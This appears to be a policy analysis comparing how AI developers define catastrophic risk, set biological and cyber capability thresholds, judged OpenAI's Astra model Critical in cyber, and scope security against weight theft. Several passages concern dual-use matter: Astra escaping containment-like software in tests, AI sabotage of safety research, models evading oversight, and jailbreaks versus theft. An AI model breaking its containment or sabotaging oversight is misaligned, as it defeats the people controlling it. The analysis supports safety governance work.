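Anthropic's definition is the hardest to compare. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, roughly a threat to humanity or to global systems, and Anthropic explicitly declines to adopt any statutory definition. Some of its thresholds are more specific. In April 2026, the threshold for novel weapons required damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but by July Anthropic had lowered it to consequences comparable to COVID-19's or worse.

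Anthropic measures the severity of sabotage by a model by how much it changes the probability of a catastrophe. Its first risk report, from February 2026, gives priority to sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by 50%. If the catastrophe has probability p and would do harm H, its expected harm is pH. Sabotage that raises the probability to 1.5p adds 0.5pH, so Anthropic treats it as about half as bad as the original risk. This measure can cover acts that cause no immediate harm, such as a model tampering with safety research.

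### What a high or low threshold does

OpenAI chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude." Anthropic similarly argues that concentrating on a few threats should produce more robust safeguards than spreading its staff across many, and that some of those safeguards will also help against other threats. Both companies say they handle lesser harms in other ways, such as usage rules and monitoring for abuse. This division is reasonable, but preventing a $50 billion harm then depends on policies that may have no capability threshold and no rule for holding back a model.

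A lower threshold includes more events and different kinds of events. Several cyberattacks have cost more than $1 billion, usually because criminals or a hostile state disrupted software that many companies share. A developer can study these cases and estimate how often they happen. Nobody has comparable records for attacks that kill thousands, and the few such attacks, such as September 11, had little in common with an engineered pandemic. A developer that sets its threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion is therefore planning partly for events that already occur, while one that sets it at thousands of deaths has to rely mainly on hypothetical scenarios.

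The definitions also differ on whether harm has to come from one event. California requires a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't, but its rule that severe harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy excludes most slow losses. Meta has the same rule and says it uses other processes to address catastrophic harms that "unfold gradually". But its list of catastrophic outcomes includes large-scale fraud, which usually accumulates over months or years. Meta may think that victims rarely get their money back, which would make the harm impossible to remedy, but the two parts of its framework are hard to reconcile.

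### Two definitions in one company

OpenAI uses both the high and the low threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California and EU rules, defines systemic risk as foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI says its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently because that framework reflects the company's own approach to the most serious risks and goes beyond the law in places.

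Although the legal document's severity threshold is 200 times lower, its capability thresholds are mostly not much stricter. For cyberattack and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper two of its three tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The main difference is that the legal document adds harmful manipulation, loss of control, and nuclear and radiological weapons to the list of risks, although OpenAI calls its manipulation tier exploratory and says that its safeguards are principally against biological and chemical threats. The choice of which risks to list may therefore influence safeguards more than the severity threshold does.

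Anthropic also has two definitions, and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report released with that model in April 2026, gives both. The Responsible Scaling Policy uses the plain meaning. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company uses for legal purposes, gives more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage as examples of large-scale harm. Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate so that its voluntary policy can focus on the catastrophic risks the company considers most important, without having to cover every legal obligation. Keeping them separate probably also gives Anthropic more freedom to revise the voluntary policy, since California requires developers to follow the framework they publish under its law. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended that new legislation use California's definition, which has the lower threshold.

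OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries of the legal threshold count only deaths, but California's law also counts serious injuries. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and seriously injured about 50 more, so it would meet California's test on casualties but not a test of 50 deaths. Both companies present their figures as examples, not limits, so leaving out injuries probably wouldn't excuse them from assessing such an attack.

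### Three test cases

Three invented cases show how much the definitions differ. In the first, criminals use a model to find a flaw in widely used payroll software and shut down thousands of businesses for a week. The attack costs $2 billion and nobody dies. In the second, a chemistry graduate uses a model to make a known nerve agent and kills 60 people in a train station. In the third, several criminal groups automate investment scams and take $20 billion a year from millions of people for five years, or $100 billion in total.

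| Definition | Cyberattack, $2 billion | Poisoning, 60 deaths | Fraud wave, $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| California and New York | No, because people directed it | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help | Probably not |
| EU, systemic risk | Probably | Probably | Possibly |
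| Meta | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No | Unclear | No |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The cyberattack exceeds California's financial threshold, but its cause isn't one that California counts. The loss would count if the model had run the attack without meaningful human oversight, provided that a week of lost business qualifies as loss of property. In the poisoning case, California also excludes the model's answers if the graduate could have found much the same information without an AI model. Anthropic's policy is unclear on this case because its first threshold refers to weapons with the *potential* for catastrophic damage, and a poison that killed 60 people in one station might have killed far more in another.

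The fraud wave does fifty times as much financial damage as the cyberattack, yet fewer definitions cover it. It consists of millions of separate thefts, so it is hard to call a single incident, and fraud by human criminals isn't one of the main risk categories in either company's legal framework. Only Meta lists fraud by name. The damage, $100 billion over five years, also falls short of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions." Nor is it close to destabilizing the world economy, in the plain meaning of Anthropic's wording, because the world economy produces more than a thousand times as much in a year.

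A developer may still guard against an attack marked "no" in the table. OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm to choose which capabilities to track, not to sort individual attacks. Once it tracks a capability, its safeguards apply to small attacks as well as large ones. Its High threshold for biology and chemistry covers a model that helps a novice make known weapons, so the classifiers that should stop an attack on thousands should also stop the poisoning in the train station. OpenAI tracks cyber capabilities too, so its safeguards there should also apply to the cyberattack. It has no tracked category for fraud, so the fraud wave isn't covered in this way.

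### Whether cyberattack is catastrophic enough

The capabilities a developer leaves off its list therefore matter, and developers disagree mainly over cyberattack. OpenAI, Google and Meta all include it in their main frameworks. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and automated research, but not for cyberattack. In October 2024 the company still wrote that cyber operations "require significant investigation," according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. It dropped cyber operations in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

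The best guide to Anthropic's reasoning is a list of criteria in its risk report from the same month. Anthropic gives priority to threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood and in which AI clearly adds to the danger. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It also prioritizes threats that give little early warning, because prevention matters more when there is no time to respond. These criteria support a fair case for leaving cyberattacks out. Past attacks have cost billions of dollars but killed few people, and defenders can often see a criminal campaign growing and patch the software, an option they don't have with a contagious pathogen.

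Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that OpenAI and Google both treat cyber as a core test while Anthropic does not, and wondered whether Anthropic had dropped it because its models would reach any threshold. Mowshowitz accepted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026) that cyberattack might be "insufficiently catastrophic on its own", but still found it odd to leave out and thought Anthropic had to deal with it in practice.

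Events since February support this objection. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's own criteria mention specific reasons to expect a change, and this looks like one. Fortune (2026) reported fears of attacks that would take down banks, power grids, hospitals or water systems. Such an attack could kill people and wouldn't necessarily start small. Some researchers told Fortune that it was unclear how much the new models added, because smaller, freely available ones could already find several of the same flaws. Their doubt is about how much Anthropic adds to the danger, not how severe the harm could be.

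In practice, Anthropic has managed cyber risk outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It released Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, mainly for defensive work, and said this decision did not stem from the policy. For the next generation, Anthropic put safeguards against high-risk cyber tasks on the public version, Fable 5, and limited the version without them to trusted partners. Its compliance framework covers cyber offense, and its threat intelligence staff look for hacking and fraud by users. In September, Anthropic (2026) published examples of the most notable misuse it had disrupted since December 2025. Only one of these, a case of illicit copying, involved its strongest class of models.

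These measures show that Anthropic takes cyberattack seriously, but they don't justify omitting it from the policy. The omission makes Anthropic's decisions harder for outsiders to check. As rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, cyber capability accounted for more of the changes in the company's report than anything else, yet it had no chapter or risk rating of its own. OpenAI's position was easier to check. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, a level its framework had defined sixteen months earlier. Anthropic was at least as cautious with Mythos Preview, but its policy had no published cyber threshold against which anyone could judge the decision.

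## How capability thresholds are drawn

A severity threshold sets how much harm counts, but developers can only test what a model is able to do, not how many deaths it would cause. A capability threshold is therefore defined by an ability that would make the harm more likely, such as guiding a science graduate through the production of a known weapon.

### Why developers limit ability instead of risk

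The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry association that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares four kinds of threshold. A risk threshold puts a number on the likelihood or severity of harm, which is what people care about, but the estimates are very uncertain. A compute threshold limits the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what the model can do. An outcome-based threshold is defined by how much a model would contribute to a particular attack, but realistic attacks are hard to specify. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, since a model's abilities are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power.

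Some arithmetic shows why risk is so hard to estimate. If n groups a year attempt an attack that would do harm H, and a model raises each group's chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the expected harm that the model adds each year is

n × (p₁ − p₀) × H

Tests before release can provide evidence about p₁ − p₀ but not about n, which depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack and how many of them the police catch first. If n could be anything from one attempt a decade to ten a year, the answer varies a hundredfold, however good the tests are. The American design basis threat doesn't establish the number of attempts either.

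Developers consider probability later. Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI assesses how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place. Google considers how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. Google's thresholds also partly account for probability, since they refer to expected harm. Tests can't measure expected harm directly, so Google's evaluators must infer it from how a model performs in scenarios they have chosen.

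Developers' preference for abilities they can test also affects which dangers get a threshold. When OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its secondary list in 2025, one of its reasons was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. That explains why OpenAI can't measure the ability, but it doesn't make the ability less dangerous. OpenAI's stronger reason was that a would-be bomb maker still has to obtain fissile material and specialized equipment, even with a model's help.

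### Who the user is

Most thresholds specify a type of user, because whether a model's help matters depends on who receives it. For example, a clear explanation of a standard laboratory method could supply what a chemistry graduate is missing but would teach a professor nothing new.

The user described in a threshold is most often a person with a basic technical education, such as the graduate in Anthropic's first row or OpenAI's "novice," who can be anyone with a basic background in a relevant field. In Anthropic's row on novel weapons, the user is a well-funded team. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. Its current policy no longer has this threshold, and mentions users backed by powerful states only under automated AI research. Some thresholds involve no human user, such as OpenAI's highest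 level for cyberattack, which concerns what a model can do by itself.

The type of user specified in a threshold affects how a developer can test for it. If the user is a graduate, the developer can recruit graduates for an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. The world's leading weapons specialists are hard to recruit, so a developer that wants to find out whether a model could replace them has to rely on benchmark questions and expert opinion. If there is no human user, evaluators can give the model a goal and watch what it does, but they have to decide how much human help a test can include and still count as unassisted.

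Microsoft's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025, bases its thresholds on both the user's skill and the weapon's novelty. A model reaches the High level if it gives meaningful help to an expert with a new weapon, or to someone with a general science education with a known one. It reaches Critical if it helps an expert with a *highly dangerous* new weapon, or makes a known one much easier for a person with little skill. Microsoft treats these last two cases as equally serious even though the new weapon is far worse, presumably because unskilled people far outnumber experts.

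### Biological and chemical thresholds

Developers agree most closely on the threshold for helping non-experts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the frameworks of all six companies included a version of a threshold for models that significantly help people with little scientific training to get, make or use biological weapons, compared with the other resources available to them. The details differ, and the companies agree less about more skilled users.

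| Threshold | User | What the model must make possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining a weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploying it | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Developing and deploying a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
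| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic technical background | Creating a known threat | The tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or production by the model alone | None stated |
| Google, critical level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Google, tracked level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Attacks that do significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |

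Anthropic describes the user in its second row in the most detail. It chose a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs because it wants to consider realistic teams. To meet the threshold, the model must let this team go from design to deployment without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. Anthropic compares this with a world where the best available AI is from 2023.

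Anthropic last revised this row on May 26, 2026, when it lowered the required harm to the scale of COVID-19. In the changelog, Anthropic says only that the change was made "to better track the threat model of concern." It doesn't explain what was wrong with the old wording or what evidence prompted the change. The threshold now covers more weapons because the required harm is lower. But replacing a specialist is a demanding test, and a model could speed up a team's work considerably without passing it. Under the 2025 threshold for state programs, a model could qualify by making development substantially faster.

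The threshold in the first row has become less specific. In May 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic assessed it by comparing what attackers could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. Version 3.4 contains none of these details. They matter because a model that barely helps a graduate over a weekend might help a great deal over a year.

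OpenAI's High level is close to Anthropic's first row, but its Critical level differs from the second. For Critical, OpenAI asks whether a model can enable an expert to develop something comparable to a new "Class A" agent (the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's highest-priority group, which includes smallpox and anthrax), whereas Anthropic asks whether the model can stand in for the expert. A model could be very useful to a leading virologist long before it could replace one, so it might well reach OpenAI's level first. A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level without a human user if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish.

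The companies' baselines matter because AI keeps improving the ordinary alternatives. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, and each of five generations of models adds two percentage points. The fifth generation raises the chance to 11%, even though no model adds much compared with the previous generation. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as the argument for fixing the baseline at a particular year, since a moving baseline can hide a dangerous rise. It also warns that a fixed baseline may become too inflexible. A model that offers nothing beyond what competitors already sell could still exceed the 2021 baseline by a wide margin.

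All the companies qualify the help with a word such as "significant," "meaningful" or "material," and the Forum acknowledges that this leaves each developer to judge how much help is too much. The companies also haven't agreed on which combination of tests is sufficient. Knowledge may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. A model that crosses the shared threshold does not necessarily enable a novice to make a weapon. The Forum therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

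### Google's tracked levels

Google's thresholds were originally all "critical capability levels," at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" below them in some areas. Flynn, King and Dragan explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025, updated April 2026) that the purpose is to find less extreme risks sooner.

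The tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers the same users as the critical level but requires less harm. A model reaches it if it creates a material risk of attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe." Google puts no number on severe harm, so the boundary between the two levels is unclear.

The two levels differ more clearly in procedure. At either level, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model outside the company. At a critical level, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. Google also recommends a minimum level of security for each critical level and sets an "alert threshold" below each one. A model that passes this threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model passes the alert threshold but Google decides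 it is still far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold.

Google has only one other tracked level, for models that might evade oversight. It has none for cyberattack, so there is no threshold there below the critical level.

### Cyber thresholds

Developers have no shared cyber threshold comparable to the biology threshold for non-experts. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Google has one critical level, for models that help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. It doesn't specify what kind of user the model would be helping.

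A model reaches High, one of OpenAI's two capability levels, if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. A hardened system is one that engineers have protected to make it difficult to break into.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools, it can find zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) and turn them into working attacks of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention." The second is that it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI worries that such a model would let a single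 attacker cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself.

When OpenAI published these definitions in April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high." Less than seventeen months later, OpenAI decided that a model had reached Critical.

### The assessment of Astra

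After a few days of internal tests and consultation with experts, OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. It released Astra two days later, with tighter limits on who could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026).

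OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI gave this result limited weight because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another and used that instead.

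To get around this problem, OpenAI built a version with 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two unknown flaws. Other tests, some run by the security company Irregular, also showed a large improvement.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Working out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
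| Sandbox Bench | Breaking software like that which helps contain OpenAI's own models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Long attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

An improvement over an earlier model doesn't establish that the new one has crossed a threshold. The most relevant evidence came when OpenAI's experts tested Astra against widely used, hardened software, including a browser and an operating system. The experts gave it a goal, the source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

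Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, it found several unknown flaws and took less than 12 hours to use one of them to gain control that an ordinary user should not have.

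### What the wording settles

The definition of Critical refers to unknown flaws, so a perfect score on ExploitBench could not have been enough on its own to meet it. The definition also requires working attacks, which excludes a model that only finds flaws. A model that needs a skilled researcher to direct it does not qualify either, and OpenAI designed its expert tests with that in mind.

The word "many" is much less precise. OpenAI reports two successes from its own expert tests. Irregular's results add phones, other browsers and cloud databases, which makes the claim more convincing, but the framework has no number or list of systems for judging whether a model has broken into enough of them.

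"Hardened" is even more difficult to define. OpenAI's experts counted the public release of a major browser as hardened, which seems fair, since its makers spend heavily on security. But OpenAI also reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets," and that Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's top category. Someone who took "hardened" to mean the best-defended systems could conclude from the same evidence that Astra fell short of the threshold.

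The browser test also shows why the phrase "without human intervention" matters. Astra did the technical work alone, but the experts noticed that the first target was too weak and told it to try again. This help hardly matters for misuse, because a criminal whose attack failed on the real browser would also tell Astra to try again, which takes no special skill. It matters more for a model acting on its own, since nobody would be there to point out the mistake. OpenAI's public summaries use a looser phrase than the framework. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, describes Astra as able to do this "without a person guiding each step," which allows for guidance on some steps.

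OpenAI's rules allow for this kind of uncertainty. An internal group reviews the test results and makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence rather than any single score. OpenAI's judgment on Astra was reasonable, particularly since underrating the model could have been much worse than overrating it. But the same rules and test results could also have supported rating Astra only High, and a company in more of a hurry might have done so.

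### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

OpenAI tightened its controls on August 7, although it did not yet claim that Astra had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had used this rule first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons, but it could no longer rule this out.

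The rule grew out of an earlier change in Anthropic's policy. The first version relied on tests specified in advance, with a safety buffer below each threshold. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024 because the tests went out of date too quickly and the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. From then on, it required "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to add safeguards when the evidence is ambiguous instead of waiting for proof that the model is dangerous.

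The logic is similar to that of insurance. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, L the expected loss from releasing such a model without the matching safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth having whenever pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

If the loss from not acting when a model has crossed a threshold would be 100 times the cost of acting, a developer should act once there is more than a 1% chance that the model has crossed it. Waiting until crossing is more likely than not would make sense only if the loss were less than twice the cost. No developer publishes its estimate of that chance, so outsiders can't tell whether "cannot rule out" means 1% or 40%.

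The rule is most useful against a known weakness of capability tests, which reveal only what evaluators managed to get out of a model. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better tools or longer runs could bring out more capability. The rule also saves time. OpenAI needed 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion about Astra, and its staff were already working with the model during that period.

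Safety measures can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake such work for an attack, even when it is unrelated to security. According to Axios, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review a flagged action, while a flagged task run through the API stops. OpenAI also reported that a significant number of its internal projects involving Astra were still on hold on August 18 because they did not yet meet the new security requirements.

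A less obvious drawback of classifying a model as a precaution is that the developer can leave open whether it has reached the threshold. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology on this basis, and says further laboratory trials could change that conclusion. It bases the decision on four tests of laboratory knowledge, three of which require roughly the score needed to rank in the top fifth of experts. Astra passed three of the four, but one of those passes depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. On that test, Astra scored 63% against a pass mark of 80%, and counting every refusal as correct raised the score to 90%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and OpenAI's choice of the higher one is consistent with a rule that requires evidence of safety.

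OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical level in biology. Astra scored below the pass marks on four tests of biological design, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. But it describes those marks as preliminary and says that three of them, which it based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, were difficult to set. Astra was well below most of the marks, so the conclusion is probably right. Still, OpenAI relied on newer and less certain tests to rule out the higher level than it did to assume the lower one.

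Developers can also take precautions while formally concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out" its threshold for automated AI research had become increasingly difficult, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, much like the analysis its policy would have required if the model had crossed. The practical result was close to that of a "cannot rule out" finding.

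The rule also doesn't always trigger everything that a threshold requires. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 7, OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not meet its stricter security controls, and it released the model in September without having revised the framework. By then it had publicly said that safeguards for such a model must cover malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself, and it had judged Astra's safeguards sufficient against both. The framework doesn't specify whether such an announcement is enough to end a halt, or whether a halt should begin while the company is still unsure that a model is Critical.

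## How strong an attacker the safeguards assume

A capability threshold describes the person a model would help. The engineers who build safeguards also have to consider who might try to bypass those safeguards, which may be a different person. For example, a chemistry graduate who could never break into a data center could use model weights that a skilled thief had put online.

An attacker's strength depends mainly on skill, money, time, inside access and state backing. Skill determines which weaknesses an attacker can find, and money can pay for tools, stolen passwords or bribes that make up for missing skill. An attacker with more time can wait for someone to make a mistake. Inside access can make the rest unnecessary, since an employee who already works with the model's weights doesn't have to break in. State backing adds powers that criminals lack, such as legal cover, agents who can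 recruit or threaten staff, and the ability to tap communications or force a supplier to cooperate.

### RAND's attacker classes

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues combined these characteristics into a single scale in RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, and both Google and Anthropic now refer to it. The scale has five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), each matched to a security level (SL) that should stop it. The classes describe the size of an operation, so one attacker's operations can fall into different classes.

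| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with general security skills, for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One such person with their own attack tools, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
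| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists with state resources, for a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The gaps between attacker classes are uneven. A company at SL4 has prepared for a $10 million operation, but a state that made the same theft a national priority could spend a hundred times as much. RAND says a system at one of the lower levels should be likely to stop the matching attacker, but a system at SL5, the highest level, could only plausibly do so.

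*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular of a RAND report its chief executive co-wrote, lists 38 distinct ways to attack weights. The RAND report estimates which classes of attacker could carry out each one, then proposes measures for each security level (SL). The measures were not intended as a standard that companies could certify against. Google uses RAND's levels as goals and chooses its own measures, so two companies that both claim SL3 may have quite different protections.

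RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from July 2026, applies the same method to a harder problem, protecting the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It lists 44 ways to attack them and sets out five levels matched to the same attackers. Someone can pass on an insight in a short conversation or remember it after seeing a screen, so limits on copying files offer little protection. RAND describes the framework as a way to assess protection, not as a set of rules.

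In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which starts to work out what SL5 would require of AI data centers in practice. They aimed to keep any loss of researchers' productivity small.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. RAND's scale can accommodate this because it classifies operations, but its class names become misleading. If one person with an AI model can do the work of ten professionals, that person's operation belongs in OC3, and a company that chose SL2 because it expected only lone hackers has chosen too low a level.

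### Which attackers each framework covers

Google recommends a RAND security level for each of its critical thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 security standard instead listed the types of attacker it did and did not cover. OpenAI and Meta don't use the RAND levels in their main frameworks.

| Framework | Attackers in scope | Attackers out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 security (May 2025) | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to systems that process weights, untargeted state campaigns | State programs that target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable abilities, employees with such access |
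| Anthropic, version 3.4, known weapons | Individuals and small teams; opportunistic thieves | Better-resourced attackers |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, novel weapons (industry-wide) | Well-resourced teams; roughly SL4 | Attackers under a credible safety regime |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, automated research (industry-wide) | Users backed by top states, and insiders up to the CEO; roughly SL4 | Attackers under a credible safety regime, for theft |
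| Google, weapons, cyber and manipulation | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups; "SL2+" | State operations that call for a higher level |
| Google, accelerated AI research | Crime syndicates and insiders; SL3 | State operations that call for a higher level |
| Google, fully automated AI research | Standard state operations; SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Top-priority state operations |
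| OpenAI | Malicious users and thieves, without a ranking | None by name |
| Meta | State and non-state, skilled and unskilled, depending on the scenario | Depends on the scenario |
| EU code of practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders, and others the developer expects | For the developer to justify |

SL2+ is Google's own addition to RAND's scale. It supplements SL2 with measures such as a team that looks for insider risks, background checks, round-the-clock incident response, and mock attacks by testers who imitate well-resourced groups. Google justifies this level for biological and chemical weapons by arguing that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. That argument is good if the thief and the user are the same person, but weaker if a capable group steals the weights for another reason and then sells or leaks them. Google acknowledges this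 possibility when it says a leak could be highly damaging.

Google reasons differently about cyberattack. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model with strong hacking skills, but recommends only SL2+ because defenders could use AI to protect themselves, society could adapt, and stronger security would slow innovation. Google therefore bases this level on how much damage the theft would do and the drawbacks of preventing it, not on how strong the likely thief is. If defenders adapt more slowly than Google expects, SL2+ will be too low even though Google has identified the right attacker.

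The EU's code of practice leaves more of the choice to developers. Each company that signs it must write down a security goal that names the attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders not working for a state, and any other attackers the company expects given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The code doesn't require SL3 or any other RAND level. A company could exclude state attackers if it had reason not to expect them, although the developer of a leading model would find that hard to defend.

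### The insiders Anthropic excluded

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision to a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning employees who work for or under pressure from a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders."

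Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because skill is not part of the definition. Basic insiders, who have no such access, stayed within the scope of the safeguards.

Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. ASL-3 applied to two capability thresholds at the time: helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher. For weapons, Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. For AI research, it argued that the danger came mainly from AI systems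 sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft.

The danger requires many users if each one is unlikely to succeed. If access to the model gives each of 1,000 malicious users an extra 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack, the expected number of additional attacks is one, compared with 0.001 for a single user. But one organized group with an extra 20% chance would add as much risk as 200 such users, and one theft of the model could give that group access.

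Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published later the same month, gives some support to the assumption that any one attacker is unlikely to succeed. The experts Anthropic consulted said that making these weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill and is prone to failure. Anthropic withheld the details of its scenarios to avoid encouraging attempts, which is sensible but leaves outsiders unable to check the numbers. It was also uncertain how many potential attackers there are and how long they would need access, and the argument for excluding insiders depends on both.

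In any given month, a jailbreak is probably more likely than theft of the model's weights to give many people access, because anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak and post it online. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, usually within days or weeks, but nobody can recall stolen weights.

Suppose attackers find ten jailbreaks a year, and each gives 100 malicious users a week of access, for a total of 1,000 user-weeks. Suppose also that each year there is a 1% chance that someone steals the weights and publishes them, giving 1,000 malicious users permanent access. One year's risk of theft then adds an expected 520 user-weeks for every year the stolen copy stays in use, so after two years the expected damage is about the same as from that year's jailbreaks. These figures are invented, but they show that theft can matter about as much as jailbreaks even when it is a thousand times rarer.

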